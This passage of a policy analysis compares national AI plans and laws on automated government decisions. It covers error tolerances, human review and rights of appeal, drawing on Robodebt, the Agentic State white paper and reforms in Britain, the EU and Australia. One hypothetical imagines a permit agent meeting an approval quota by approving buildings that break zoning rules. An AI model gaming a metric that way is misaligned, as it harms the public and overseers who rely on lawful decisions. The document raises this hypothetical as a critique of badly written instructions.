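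Under any of these readings, the figure is a target rather than an error tolerance, since nothing has to happen if an authority misses it. It also combines all kinds of mistakes, so an authority could eliminate most of its wrongful payments, begin refusing more people who qualify, and still report progress.

The speed target may work against human review. Under the target, a permit that now takes ten working days should take no more than five. A reviewer who needs two days to reach a refused application would use 40% of the new limit. Good software could save enough time elsewhere to make room for that review, but a manager short of time will see it as the obvious thing to cut.

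Mira, an assistant through which people can use UAE government services in their own language, is due to open to all users in March 2027, which will give the government more to measure. The Cabinet has told every federal body to connect its services to it. Sky News Arabia's *الإمارات تكشف لأول مرة عن "برج مراقبة الوكلاء" لمتابعة قرارات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that in October the minister for artificial intelligence, Omar Al Olama, presented an "agent control tower" for following AI decisions. A central office that sees every agent's decisions would be well placed to sample them, count errors and halt a system, but it would need an error limit to act on, and the government has not announced one.

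### Britain, Australia and Canada

Britain's main plan is *A blueprint for modern digital government*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in January 2025. It sets no target for the share of services to automate. A review the department published with it estimated that full digitisation could bring more than £45 billion a year in savings and productivity gains. The blueprint's safeguards are only general commitments to trust, responsibility and accountability in the use of AI.

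The *AI Playbook for the UK Government*, which the Government Digital Service issued a month later, turns those commitments into advice for officials. The fourth of its ten principles is to have meaningful human control at the right stages, and it expects people to validate high-risk decisions that AI has influenced. It acknowledges that no one can build a model that never makes things up, and recommends testing before launch, regular checks afterwards and feedback from users. It does not set an acceptable error rate. It includes contestability and redress among its ethical themes but leaves each department to decide how people can appeal.

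"The right stages" for human review will be harder to identify once agents do the work. The British government plans trials of agents for public services by 2027. When software drafts a letter, an official should clearly check it before sending it. When an agent completes a form in several steps, an official who reads only the finished form could miss a mistake in an earlier step.

Australia's *AI Plan for the Australian Public Service*, from November 2025, is mostly about public servants' own use of AI. Every employee is to get training and access to generative AI tools, and each agency is to appoint a chief AI officer. The plan also creates a committee to review high-risk uses, but it examines systems and does not check individual decisions.

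Such a committee can catch errors that a caseworker cannot. The averaging rule itself was wrong, and experts who reviewed it before launch could have rejected it for everyone at once, but only if they had an honest description of it. The proposal that went to the Australian Cabinet in 2015 left averaging out, so a committee relying on that proposal would not have known to object.

Services Australia, which now runs the benefits that Robodebt targeted, commits in its 2025–27 automation and AI strategy to using the technology lawfully, fairly and transparently, with people at the centre. These principles are general enough that its predecessor, the Department of Human Services, could have agreed to most of them in 2015.

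Canada published an AI strategy for its federal public service in March 2025, covering the years to 2027. Its priorities are a centre of expertise, secure and responsible use, training, and openness about where the government uses AI. The strategy relies on the federal directive on automated decision-making for rules on individual decisions and does not set its own.

The table compares what the governments have published. For the UAE, the entries reflect the official announcements and summaries.

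| Plan | Automation target | Error tolerance | Human review | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE framework, April 2026 | Number: 50% in two years | Silence; performance assessed in phases, with no limit | Silence | Silence |
| UAE governance framework, May 2026 | Number: at least 50% | Silence; teams choose their own indicators | Silence | Silence |
| UAE service design guide, August 2026 | None of its own | Silence | General principle: an employee steps in when needed | General principle: users can object |
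| UAE strategy, November 2026 | Number: 50% | Silence; 90% improvement is a target without a baseline | Silence | Silence |
| UK blueprint, January 2025 | None | Silence | General principle: accountability | Silence |
| UK AI Playbook, February 2025 | None | General principle: test and monitor | General principle: people validate high-risk decisions | General principle: contestability and redress |
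| Australian public service AI plan, November 2025 | None for casework | Silence | Procedure for high-risk systems, none for individual cases | Silence |
| Canadian AI strategy, March 2025 | None | Silence | Left to the federal directive | Left to the federal directive |

None of these plans specifies an acceptable error rate. The UAE's plans contain the most numbers, mainly targets for how much the government will automate, how fast it will work and how much it will improve.

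### Does the law already cover it?

Governments have good reasons for leaving safeguards out of a national plan. The plan covers both parking permits and child protection, and no single error rate would suit both. Rules on giving reasons, review and appeal usually exist already in general administrative law, data protection law and departmental guidance. If a plan restated them in simpler words, officials might follow the summary and miss an exception. On this view, a plan should set out the government's goals and leave the limits on how it pursues them to the law.

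The argument is strongest when the plan identifies for officials the rules that apply. Canada's strategy refers officials to its directive, and the British Playbook refers teams to data protection law, so an official in either country can find out what she must do to automate a refusal.

It is weaker for the UAE, where the target came first. The press reported a federal decree-law on AI in government only in December, more than seven months after the April announcement and after the first AI agents had started work. Al Amir (2026), in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*, reports that the law requires human oversight in proportion to risk and preserves people's existing rights to object and to challenge decisions. These provisions cover much of what had been missing on review and appeal, but the Cabinet has yet to issue the general regulations that will govern how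 agencies use AI. Al Amir mentions no limit on errors.

General law seldom sets a limit on error rates. People have a right to appeal whether an agency gets 1% or 30% of its decisions wrong, and a successful appeal does not by itself stop the system. General law can therefore explain why a plan leaves out review and appeal, but it does much less to explain why the plan sets no error limit. A plan that covers very different services could still require each agency to publish a limit for each service before launch and to suspend the system if a sample shows that errors exceed it.

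Existing appeal rights may also be inadequate for the volume of cases. Robodebt processed as many cases in a week as had previously been processed in a year. If 5% of the people in a caseload of 20,000 appealed, such an increase would raise appeals from 1,000 a year to 1,000 a week. A government that plans to automate half its work can estimate this increase in advance and decide how many more reviewers and tribunal members it will need. The UAE's published targets include training for 80,000 employees but no figure for the staff who will hear objections.

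## What think-tank and international blueprints specify

Think tanks can give an accuracy figure more freely than a cabinet can, since nobody will hold them to it when an agency wrongly refuses someone. One blueprint from outside government gives such a figure for benefit claims. It also discusses whether human review is always worth the cost, a question the national plans do not address.

### A target of 97%

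*The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, May 2025) describes a government in which AI agents handle most casework from start to finish. Officials would set the targets, take over exceptions and oversee high-value decisions. The paper is a white paper of the Global Government Technology Centre Berlin, which the World Economic Forum and the German organisation GovTech Campus Deutschland launched in 2024. Its lead author, Luukas Ilves, is a former chief information officer of Estonia.

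One suggested task for an agent is to process routine benefit claims "with over 97 percent accuracy" and explain its decisions in plain language. The agent would decide each claim, flag unusual cases and track its own accuracy. At exactly 97 percent, an agency that decides a million claims would get 30,000 wrong.

This is a target rather than an error tolerance, because the paper attaches no consequence to missing it. The paper also doesn't separate wrongful refusals from wrongful payments or define "routine", so an agency could raise its score by passing difficult claims to staff. Letting the system track its own accuracy is a bigger weakness. If Robodebt's software had checked its debts against its own averaging rule, it would have reported almost perfect accuracy, because it did the division correctly. Someone has to check the decisions against the law and the payslips.

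A second example shows how a numerical goal can go wrong. Ilves and colleagues imagine telling an agent to approve 90% of construction permits within ten days while rigorously enforcing zoning and climate standards. They probably mean that 90% of applicants should get a decision within ten days, but the instruction literally sets a quota for approvals. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 150 of the applications break the zoning rules. The agent can lawfully approve only 850, so it must either miss its target of 900 or approve 50 buildings that break the rules. An experienced official would ask what the minister meant, whereas the agent is supposed to keep "adjusting its approach on the fly to meet performance metrics".

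The paper's ideas about lawmaking would make errors harder to count. It proposes that legislators set broad goals and let agents adjust the specific rules and thresholds. But an error rate measures decisions against the law, so if the income limit for a benefit moves every month, fewer errors may mean better decisions or only a more generous limit. A claimant would also need to find out which limit applied on the day the agent refused her. The paper raises the question of how governments could test and reverse such changes, but doesn't discuss how the changes affect the accuracy figure.

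### Is human review an overhead?

Each chapter of the white paper ends with questions for governments. In the chapter on internal workflows, Ilves and colleagues ask at what point a human in the loop becomes "an unnecessary overhead", and whether officials in some areas should have to justify insisting on human review. They also ask whether the "right to a human" should be absolute, or should come with a longer wait or a threshold cost so that people don't overuse it and make the automated system unviable.

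The manual step that the minister added to Robodebt was an overhead because it could not correct the faulty rule. A reviewer who approves everything also gives ministers an excuse to say that a human decided.

Making people pay a fee or wait longer to reach a human is much harder to defend. People the agency wrongly refused would have to pay or wait to have its mistake corrected, and waiting is hardest for those with no other income. The government could refund the fee to people who turn out to be right, but it couldn't undo the wait. Heavy demand for a human may also mean that the system is making many mistakes, and a fee or longer wait would reduce that demand and make the mistakes harder to detect.

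Version 1.0 does not cover the governance and regulation of AI, including safety and ethics, in depth, but its chapter on rulemaking sketches four requirements that a legal framework might include. Agencies would log the reasoning steps behind every decision and link every agent to a responsible person or institution. People would have to be able to contest or override high-risk decisions while the system is running. Services would publish their error rates, along with measures of fairness and quality, over time, not only at launch.

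The last item matters because a system can be accurate when it starts and then get worse as claimants' circumstances or the rules change. According to *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025), agents put particular strain on public-sector oversight that relies on separate units and one-off approvals. Regular publication would help with that, although an agency could publish a rising error rate for years without having to act on it. The item on contestation covers only high-risk decisions, which are left undefined. Someone refused a £40 monthly housing supplement would have no protection unless the refusal counted as high risk. Contesting a decision while the system is running is also closer to human review than to an appeal, because most people find out about a decision only when the letter arrives.

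Ilves and colleagues also suggest that agents could learn from appeals, and even from the emotions people show when using a service online, and adjust the rules in response. Officials ignored the Robodebt appeals, but an agent that detected twenty similar tribunal defeats might have caught the fault in months. However, it would learn only from people who appeal, so those who gave up would have no influence on the rule.

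### What the October 2025 version adds

Ilves and Kilian presented a new version at the Tallinn Digital Summit in October 2025, with more than 20 contributors, including Ukraine's first deputy prime minister. It includes a layer on agent governance. ComplexDiscovery's *The Agentic State* lists the layer's main elements as cryptographic audit trails, which make later tampering detectable, structured explanations of decisions, and clear paths for escalating cases to human oversight. Donaldson (2026), in *Layer 5*, adds a registry of agents, kill switches, a history that lets officials roll back changes, and rules published as code beside the law they implement.

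According to *Vision Paper*, a blogger's summary, the new layer also includes an appeal framework meant to give citizens some control over agents that affect their lives. A legal framework would tie each agent's actions to an authorised official, so that people know who is answerable for the result.

A tamper-evident log could have shown a judge that the Dutch tax authority had left documents out of its files. In Australia, reversing decisions that came from a faulty rule took years of litigation. Rollback would help an agency find and reverse every such decision, but it can't restore a home that someone lost in the meantime.

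As these accounts describe it, most of the layer helps officials see what an agent does and stop it. None of the three specifies who would hear an appeal, a deadline for answering it, or an error limit at which someone must use the kill switch. If escalation depends on the agent noticing that it needs help, it has the same weakness as the handover in the UAE's service guide. The examples still include the permit agent that approves 90% of applications within ten days.

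### The Tony Blair Institute's savings

The Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's think tank, wants to rebuild the state around AI. Its programme goes back to *Governing in the Age of AI* (Macon-Cooney, Kakkad and colleagues, 2024), which it wrote in May 2024 with Faculty, a British company that builds AI systems. The paper estimated that AI could save the British public sector £40 billion a year after costs.

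They also asked the National Audit Office to review how it evaluates value for money, in a way that would increase departments' "tolerance for risk of failure". This would let a department spend money on a tool that might not work, whereas an error tolerance limits how often a working tool may be wrong about people. A department could reasonably accept a high risk that a project will fail but only a very low risk of errors about people. Accepting project failure might even help limit those errors, since officials who can admit that a project has failed may be quicker to shut it down.

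The Tony Blair Institute's companion paper, *Governing in the Age of AI* (July 2024), applied the programme to the DWP. The institute split the department's work into 900 tasks across 28 groups of roles and used its own tool to rate how much AI could help with each task. It estimated that AI could save 40% of staff time, worth £947 million a year at the average salary for each civil service grade.

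This method estimates what AI could do from descriptions of jobs. The Home Office's asylum pilots, by contrast, measured the time caseworkers saved, though only after specialists had checked every summary. An estimate from job descriptions depends heavily on how much checking it allows for. If DWP staff had to use a quarter of the saved time to check the software's output, the £947 million would fall to about £710 million. Mistakes also cost money later. The institute reports that in 2023 the department spent £47.3 million on staff to reconsider and defend decisions on Personal Independence Payment (PIP), the main disability benefit.

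Saving time also does not necessarily save money. The institute wants the staff who advise jobseekers to spend their share of the saved time, almost 14 million hours a year, on longer appointments and on helping more people. That may be a good use of the time, but the Treasury could not also count those hours as a cut in spending.

### Automatic approval and "earned autonomy"

The DWP paper's promising idea is that the department would use data it already holds to work out who is eligible for a benefit and approve them before they apply. Wrong data would probably cause an overpayment or a missed approval, and anyone missed could still apply in the normal way. Those errors are far less dangerous than an automatic refusal. But the institute also expects that simple decisions "can be made instantaneously", with complex ones going to staff, and it does not limit the instant decisions to approvals.

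The closest the DWP paper comes to an error tolerance is "earned autonomy", which requires a system to prove its accuracy on a new task before it gets more freedom. At the DWP, the system would first shadow human decision-makers and offer a second opinion on their cases, and the department would rate its answers. This could become a procedure for setting an error limit, but the paper gives no pass mark and no rule for withdrawing autonomy when accuracy drops.

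The department would also have to decide what counts as a right answer. If it rated the system by how often it agreed with officials, it would reward the system for copying their mistakes. The institute itself complains that tribunals overturn more than half of the PIP refusals that people appeal, by drawing a different conclusion from the same evidence. A fairer test would have experienced assessors decide a sample of cases without seeing either answer, then compare the official's and the system's decisions with theirs.

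The paper treats appeals as a cost and as evidence of bad decisions. It promises claimants a clear explanation of any decision, which they would need to appeal. It also aims to clear every backlog within a year, but has no plan for the challenges that faster decisions might bring.

### Humans in charge, eligibility automatic

The institute's January 2026 paper, *Public-Service Reform in the Age of AI* (Large and Wain, 2026), covers public services as a whole. Large and Wain write that "humans remain in charge" and that trained professionals will make decisions, but they are describing a system that collects warning signs from across public services, such as a rise in pupils' absence. In their plans for welfare, a platform would assess eligibility automatically and start support after events such as a job loss or a rent rise. They also expect eligibility checks to run around the clock without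 a professional present. These passages do not make clear whether an official would review a refusal.

Their accountability model is structured much like an error tolerance. Services would have thresholds for safety, fairness and outcomes, and crossing one would trigger support or a review. Their working example is school attendance in England, where schools submit registers every day and the system flags pupils as they approach 10% absence. Oldham Council used the data to find children at risk before they moved to secondary school, visited more than 350 homes and raised the group's attendance by four percentage points.

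A benefits office could use the same method by tracking each week the share of refusals it later reverses. Large and Wain don't propose this. Their thresholds are based partly on comparisons with similar providers, which can show that one office does worse than its neighbours but not that all of them share a mistake. Robodebt applied averaging throughout the country, so no office would have stood out.

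Citizens would be able to follow their cases on a dashboard, control how the state uses their data and give feedback while they use a service, but the paper does not provide a route of appeal. If a woman reports through the app that the system missed her payslip, her feedback may improve the service for the next claimant, but she still needs a person with the power to change her own result.

### Oversight before autonomy

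Donaldson, of the New Zealand digital agency Boost, is sceptical about the pace of these plans and argues that poor oversight, rather than the models' ability, holds agentic government back. The top layer of his five-layer model contains audit logs, a register of what each agent may do, explanations that people can read, human review and "a real right to appeal". For a decision about a person's benefit, visa or tax, the record should show what the agent decided, on what basis and how to challenge it. He has found no country where agents' decisions meet that standard in practice, though he concedes that it is hard to prove a negative and that his search covered mostly European and English-speaking countries. Boost builds digital services for governments, so it would benefit if they spent more on oversight.

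Donaldson is unusual in publishing what would prove him wrong. An agent would have to make decisions against people, such as refusing benefits or raising tax bills, on a large scale for at least 18 months without a serious accountability failure, and the same would then have to happen in at least two comparable countries. He counts four events as serious failures:

- a senior court rules the system or its decisions unlawful
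- an official watchdog makes an adverse finding about the system as a whole
- a minister or department suspends or withdraws it
- the people affected receive compensation as a group

Counting only decisions against people is sensible, because a system that always approves would otherwise look safe. But the other conditions are too easy to meet. Robodebt was not an agent, yet it would probably have passed the first stage. In the 18 months after it expanded in September 2016, no senior court ruled against it, the Ombudsman cleared it and the government went on defending it. Carney's tribunal ruling would not have counted, because Donaldson excludes one-off successful appeals. Institutions may take years to notice a failure, so a period without scandal is weak evidence of accuracy unless someone also checks a sample of the decisions.

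| Blueprint | Error tolerance | Human review | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilves and colleagues, May 2025 | 97% accuracy as an example target, with no consequence | For exceptions and high-value decisions; open question elsewhere | Suggested for high-risk decisions only |
| October 2025 version, from published accounts | None | Escalation paths, with no required checks | A framework, with no named body |
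| Tony Blair Institute on the DWP, July 2024 | "Earned autonomy", with no pass mark | Staff take complex cases | None |
| Large and Wain, January 2026 | Thresholds for services, none for wrong decisions | Professionals decide, but eligibility is automatic | None |
| Donaldson, June 2026 | A list of serious failures, no rate | Required, without details | A right to challenge each agent's decision |

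### The cost of leaving things as they are

The best argument for moving fast is that today's administration also harms people. The Tony Blair Institute reported in 2024 that half of new PIP claimants waited more than 15 weeks for a decision, and that people's health and finances get worse while they wait. Large and Wain put the number waiting at 826,609, up from 317,216 in April 2019. The tribunal results suggest that officials are also inconsistent. Ilves and colleagues add that where corruption is a problem, fully logged decisions leave officials less room to abuse their discretion.

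A rough calculation shows how strong the argument from delay is. Suppose 1,000 people are entitled to a benefit. Officials take 15 weeks to decide each claim and make no mistakes, an assumption that favours them. An agent takes two weeks but wrongly refuses 50 people, who all appeal and win 50 weeks later. In a third arrangement, an official checks each of the agent's refusals before it takes effect, which adds four weeks and corrects all 50 errors.

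| Arrangement | Total weeks of waiting |
|---|---|
| Officials decide every claim | 1,000 × 15 = 15,000 |
| Agent decides alone | 950 × 2 + 50 × 52 = 4,500 |
| Agent approves, official checks refusals | 950 × 2 + 50 × 6 = 2,200 |

Even compared with officials who make no mistakes, the agent cuts total waiting by 70%. But 50 people bear more than half of the remaining wait, and in reality some of them would never appeal. Checking refusals halves the total again. Reducing delay is therefore a much better argument for quick approvals than for unchecked refusals. The third arrangement also creates work that the table leaves out, because officials would have to check the refusals of everyone who really isn't entitled.

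To make the comparison, a government needs to know how often its officials make mistakes now. The blueprints contain much better data on delay than on mistakes. Large and Wain's table of backlogs includes targets and pre-pandemic baselines, but every row covers waiting times or queues. Ilves and colleagues cite a survey in which 94% of British civil servants reported inefficient processes, which is a measure of staff perceptions. Donaldson gives no figures for the harm caused by delay, although slowing the use of agents would prolong that harm.

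The DWP paper gives the most detail, including figures for official error and overturned appeals. The appeal figures cover only the people who challenged a decision. If the department refused 100,000 claims, 10,000 people appealed and 5,500 won, at least 5.5% of the refusals were wrong. The true share could be several times higher, depending on how many of the other 90,000 people were also wrongly refused.

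Nobody can judge the 97% target without knowing how often officials make mistakes now. Officials had assessed 7 in 100 Disability Living Allowance claims too low, so an agent that got 97% right would more than halve such errors. For a benefit that officials already get right 99% of the time, the same agent would triple the number of wrong decisions.

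## Laws and binding rules on review and appeal

A plan can safely leave out appeals if a statute already guarantees them. Britain, the European Union, Finland, Canada, the United States and Australia have binding rules that cover automated decisions, and most of these rules give people some way to have an official review their case. None of them limits the share of automated decisions an agency may get wrong.

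### Britain's change from a ban to permission

The UK GDPR is the version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that Britain kept after leaving the EU. Until 2026, its Article 22 banned solely automated decisions with serious effects on a person unless the person had explicitly consented, a contract made the decision necessary or the law authorised it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles apply only to decisions made on or after 5 February 2026.

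According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the ICO describes the new approach as "a right of challenge with safeguards". An organisation may now automate a serious decision unless a specific restriction forbids it, and the person affected can object afterwards. This changes less for benefits, because the Social Security Act 1998 already let computers make decisions on the minister's behalf. The DWP could therefore rely on the exception for decisions that the law authorised. The change probably matters more to an authority without such a statute, such as a council that wants software to award small grants.

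Two restrictions remain, the first of which covers sensitive information such as health records. Under the ICO's draft guidance, an organisation may automate a decision based even partly on such data if the person explicitly consents. Without consent, the organisation needs a substantial public interest, and the decision must be authorised by law or necessary for a contract. Software that refused a disability benefit on the basis of medical records would therefore normally need a statute to authorise it. The second restriction stops organisations from using "recognised legitimate interest", a new list of purposes approved in advance, to justify automated decisions.

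A decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The old article used the word "solely" without defining it. The ICO's draft advises organisations to record how an official took part in each decision. They should also consider how far the decision depends on profiling, the use of software to evaluate someone's behaviour or circumstances, because a reviewer may be unable to explain or dispute a profile.

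The definition matters because an agency that wrongly believes its officials are involved will leave out the safeguards. The ICO found this problem in recruitment when it worked with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Many said their tools supported human decisions, but the ICO's evidence suggested that often no one was meaningfully involved and the tools were in effect rejecting candidates. A benefits office whose staff approve hundreds of recommendations a day could easily make the same mistake.

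### The four British safeguards

Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* lists four duties for an organisation that makes a significant, solely automated decision about someone. It must tell the person about the decision, let them make representations, offer human intervention and let them contest the result.

Suppose a council's software wrongly refuses a woman help with her rent because it counts wages from a job she has left. The council has to tell her that software made the decision. She can send proof that the job ended, ask for an official to look at the case and dispute the refusal. If she does nothing, the refusal stands. Even if she disputes it, these safeguards do not suspend the decision, so she may fall behind on the rent while she waits.

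The *Data Protection Act 2018* has parallel rules for law enforcement, which treat a decision as significant only if it has adverse effects. An authority may withhold the safeguards if they would, for example, prejudice an investigation, but an official must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. This is a useful model for cases where people cannot challenge a decision because they do not know about it. The general rules for benefits and permits rely much more on the person affected to act.

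Ministers can change how much protection the definition gives by making regulations that specify when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. Both Houses of Parliament must approve these regulations. While the law was still a bill, Open Rights Group's *Data Use and Access Bill will fail to protect public* objected that ministers could exempt systems from the safeguards regardless of the risk. A regulation that accepted a single click as meaningful involvement would have that effect, though ministers could also use the power to rule that a single click is never enough.

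The detailed guidance was still a draft when the ICO's consultation closed on 29 May 2026. Regulations that took effect on 12 May also require the ICO to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. In *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026), Burges Salmon expected the code later in the year.

Neither the Act nor the draft guidance sets an error limit, but the ICO expects organisations to have ways of finding quality problems. In its recruitment report, the ICO also expects employers to make sure candidates understand how accurate a tool is. If the ICO applied the same expectation to benefits, the woman in the example would learn how often the council's software is wrong about people like her.

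### The European Union's two laws

The EU has kept the original Article 22 of the GDPR, which the law firm Hogan Lovells calls a default prohibition on automated decisions. A member state can still pass a law allowing them, for example to automate a benefit, if the law protects people's rights and interests.

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened Article 22 of the GDPR. The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had led a bank to refuse a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. For a welfare office, this means that a score may count as the decision under Article 22 if officials almost always follow it, even when an official signs off on each case.

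The second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* of February 2025, began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. Hogan Lovells notes that the court confirmed her right to a genuine explanation of the check's logic and result, and that a complex description of the algorithm is not enough. The court suggested that an organisation could explain how much different personal data would have changed the outcome. This would be very useful in an appeal, because a person who learns, for example, that she would owe nothing if the software had used her fortnightly pay knows which evidence to send.

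In April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, which fined the tax authority over the childcare benefits scandal, published draft guidance on the right to an explanation. The European Commission has proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. The law firm Hogan Lovells expects clarifications at most and does not think the EU will move to the more permissive British approach.

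The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the systems themselves. Most AI that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits, counts as high-risk. The maker must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. The authority must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and power. Someone seriously harmed by a decision based on the system can demand an explanation of the part it played, but the Act gives them no new right to appeal the decision.

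The AI Act comes closer than the GDPR to requiring an error rate. High-risk systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the instructions must state that level and how the maker measured it. The Act sets no minimum, so if a maker declared 85%, the authority would have to judge whether that was good enough for refusing a benefit. But the authority would have the figure before it bought the system.

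The EU AI Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Robodebt's averaging and the rules in Michigan's MiDAS were of this kind, so a European copy of either would probably not be covered. The Dutch risk model would be covered because it had learned from data. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for benefit systems.

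### Fixed rules in Finland

Since 2023, Finland's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to decide a case entirely by software only if the case needs no individual judgement, or if an official has already decided the parts that do. People must write the software's rules and derive them from the law, so a model trained on old case files could not make the decision alone.

Finnish software could refuse a claim because the applicant's income exceeds a limit, but it could not decide whether she "has made reasonable efforts" to find work. She must be able to have an official reconsider the decision free of charge, unless the software gave her what she asked for, and the decision must state that it was automated. In British law, under the ICO's draft, applying a simple rule set by a human may not count as a decision at all, so the British safeguards may not apply to the cases that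 Finland allows software to decide.

Limiting automated decisions to fixed rules does not guarantee that the rules are right. A Finnish authority could not lawfully have used Robodebt's income averaging if the benefits law required actual fortnightly income. The Australian authority could not lawfully use it either, but its officials did so anyway. The free reconsideration would have helped only if the official hearing it could apply a different rule.

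### Impact levels and minimum practices in North America

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making varies its requirements according to the possible harm. Before launching a system, a department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. These range from Level I, where decisions have little impact and their effects are brief and easy to reverse, to Level IV, where the effects are very serious and permanent. Software may make decisions alone at the first two levels, but at Levels III and IV a human must make the final decision.

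This gives officials much clearer instructions than a promise of human oversight, because an official who plans to automate a refusal can look up whether a person has to make it. But the department answers the questions itself, so an optimistic official could lower the level by assuming that a wrong refusal will be easy to reverse. The directive requires departments to publish their answers, which lets outsiders object. At every level, departments must also tell people how they can challenge a decision. They have to test and monitor their systems too, but the directive does not set a failure rate at which they must switch one off.

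In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-25-21 in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. People affected should have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", a qualifier that leaves agencies considerable discretion. Agencies had a year to comply and must stop using high-impact systems that don't meet the requirements.

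An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices for a particular system after finding in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must report the waiver and review it every year. The officer who grants the waiver works for the agency that wants to use the system, though a waiver for one tool in an emergency may be sensible.

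M-25-21 applies to federal agencies, but states run SNAP and unemployment insurance, so it would not have bound Michigan's unemployment agency. The memo is also easy to replace, as its predecessor was after just over a year.

### Australia's 46 authorisations

Australia has legislated for automation one service at a time. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) counted 46 instances of primary legislation that authorise automated decisions, in fields such as migration, biosecurity, aged care and veterans' entitlements. Some only permit automation, while others add safeguards. A 2024 law on registering the sender names that appear on text messages has one of the fuller sets of safeguards.

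Since 2001, Australia's social security law has let the head of the department use computer programs to make decisions. That rule was in force throughout Robodebt, but it did not make income averaging lawful, because the program still had to apply the benefits law correctly. No official was required to show that the program did so.

The Royal Commission addressed this gap in two recommendations. Recommendation 17.1 proposed one consistent legal framework for automation in government services. People would have a clear way to seek review. Departments would explain in plain language on their websites how the process works, and make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Under Recommendation 17.2, a new or existing body would monitor and audit automated decisions for technical quality, fairness, bias and ease of use.

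Publishing the business rules might have helped most in Robodebt, because any welfare lawyer who read them could have pointed out that averaging broke the law. An audit body could have asked for the department's 2014 comparison of averaged and manual debts. But both recommendations were only that the government "should consider" acting, so it could accept them without committing to legislate. Neither included an error limit.

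Three years after the Commission reported, the government had not published a draft law. The consultation ran from November 2024 to January 2025, and the Attorney-General's Department was still considering the framework in August 2025, according to its *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026, ministers made the framework one of five AI safety priorities, but the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* commits them only to "develop" it.

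The 2024 consultation paper acknowledges that people can suffer considerable harm before reviews and court cases stop an unlawful system. It discusses safeguards, both before launch and while a system is running, that don't depend on anyone complaining. It also describes an official who approves a computer's recommendation with little or no analysis of her own. The department suggests that some such steps may affect the outcome so much that they need the same safeguards as full automation. The EU's court reached a similar position in the SCHUFA case.

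From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must describe in their privacy policies the programs they use to make or inform decisions that significantly affect people. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* notes that this includes ordinary software and cases in which a person makes the final decision. OAIC's *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026) gives organisations guidance on the duty. The change should reveal systems that agencies have not mentioned before, but because privacy policies describe an agency's general practice, they will not tell a claimant whether software refused her claim.

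### Aged care and the Chaney bill

In Australian aged care, an automated tool assesses how much support older people receive at home, and for most of a year the staff who assessed them could not override its result. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, report 834 requests for review by March 2026 and a 50% rise in demand for advocates' help. The number of requests doesn't show how many results were wrong. The Ombudsman opened an investigation, and after a revolt in the Senate the government allowed overrides, but only where a result is "clearly incorrect".

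That condition could exclude many real mistakes. An assessor may think a frail man needs ten hours of help a week when the tool gives him seven. If reasonable assessors could disagree about the figure, the tool's answer may not be clearly incorrect, and he would still get only seven hours.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 to set one standard for the whole federal government. According to Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), it would provide transparency, mandatory human override for high-risk decisions and a fast right to review. The bill would also generally prevent agencies from automating discretion, according to *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a machine-written summary from the parliamentary tracker OPAX. Agencies would have to assess risks first and give affected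 people meaningful explanations. The Ombudsman would audit systems and oversee a public register of them.

The register would tell people about automated systems they may not know exist and so cannot easily contest. Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) cites findings that at least 23 agencies used automated decision-making and only four clearly disclosed it on their websites.

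The bill is unlikely to become law. The government is working on its own framework, and a spokesperson for the Attorney-General said consultations were continuing to make sure it was "appropriate, effective, and durable". OPAX lists no stages for the bill after the day Chaney introduced it. Its summary does not mention a limit on errors, though the Ombudsman's audits could produce the figures needed to set one.

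### Automating discretion in disability insurance

While the general framework was still pending, Parliament amended the act governing the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for Australians with permanent and significant disabilities. The amendments passed on 19 August 2026 and received assent the next day, according to NDIS (2026), the scheme's website. They go further than earlier laws, allowing the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme to have computer programs make certain decisions, including some that involve discretion. Brennan and colleagues, of the University of Technology Sydney, know of no other Australian law that explicitly allows this.

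The agency wants to automate because it processes more than 660,000 payment claims a day, which it could not handle by hand, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026). The law initially covers provisions on paying claims and sorting support into groups. The minister can add other provisions by legislative instrument, which Parliament can scrutinise. The government is considering checks on applicants' age and residence.

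Before automating a decision that involves discretion, the chief executive must publish written instructions. These list circumstances that a computer can identify objectively and the outcome that always follows from each. A case that matches circumstances A to D is approved, one that matches E to H is refused, and any other goes to an official. In the memorandum's example, the program could immediately approve an inexpensive piece of equipment that is on an approved list and fits the person's plan.

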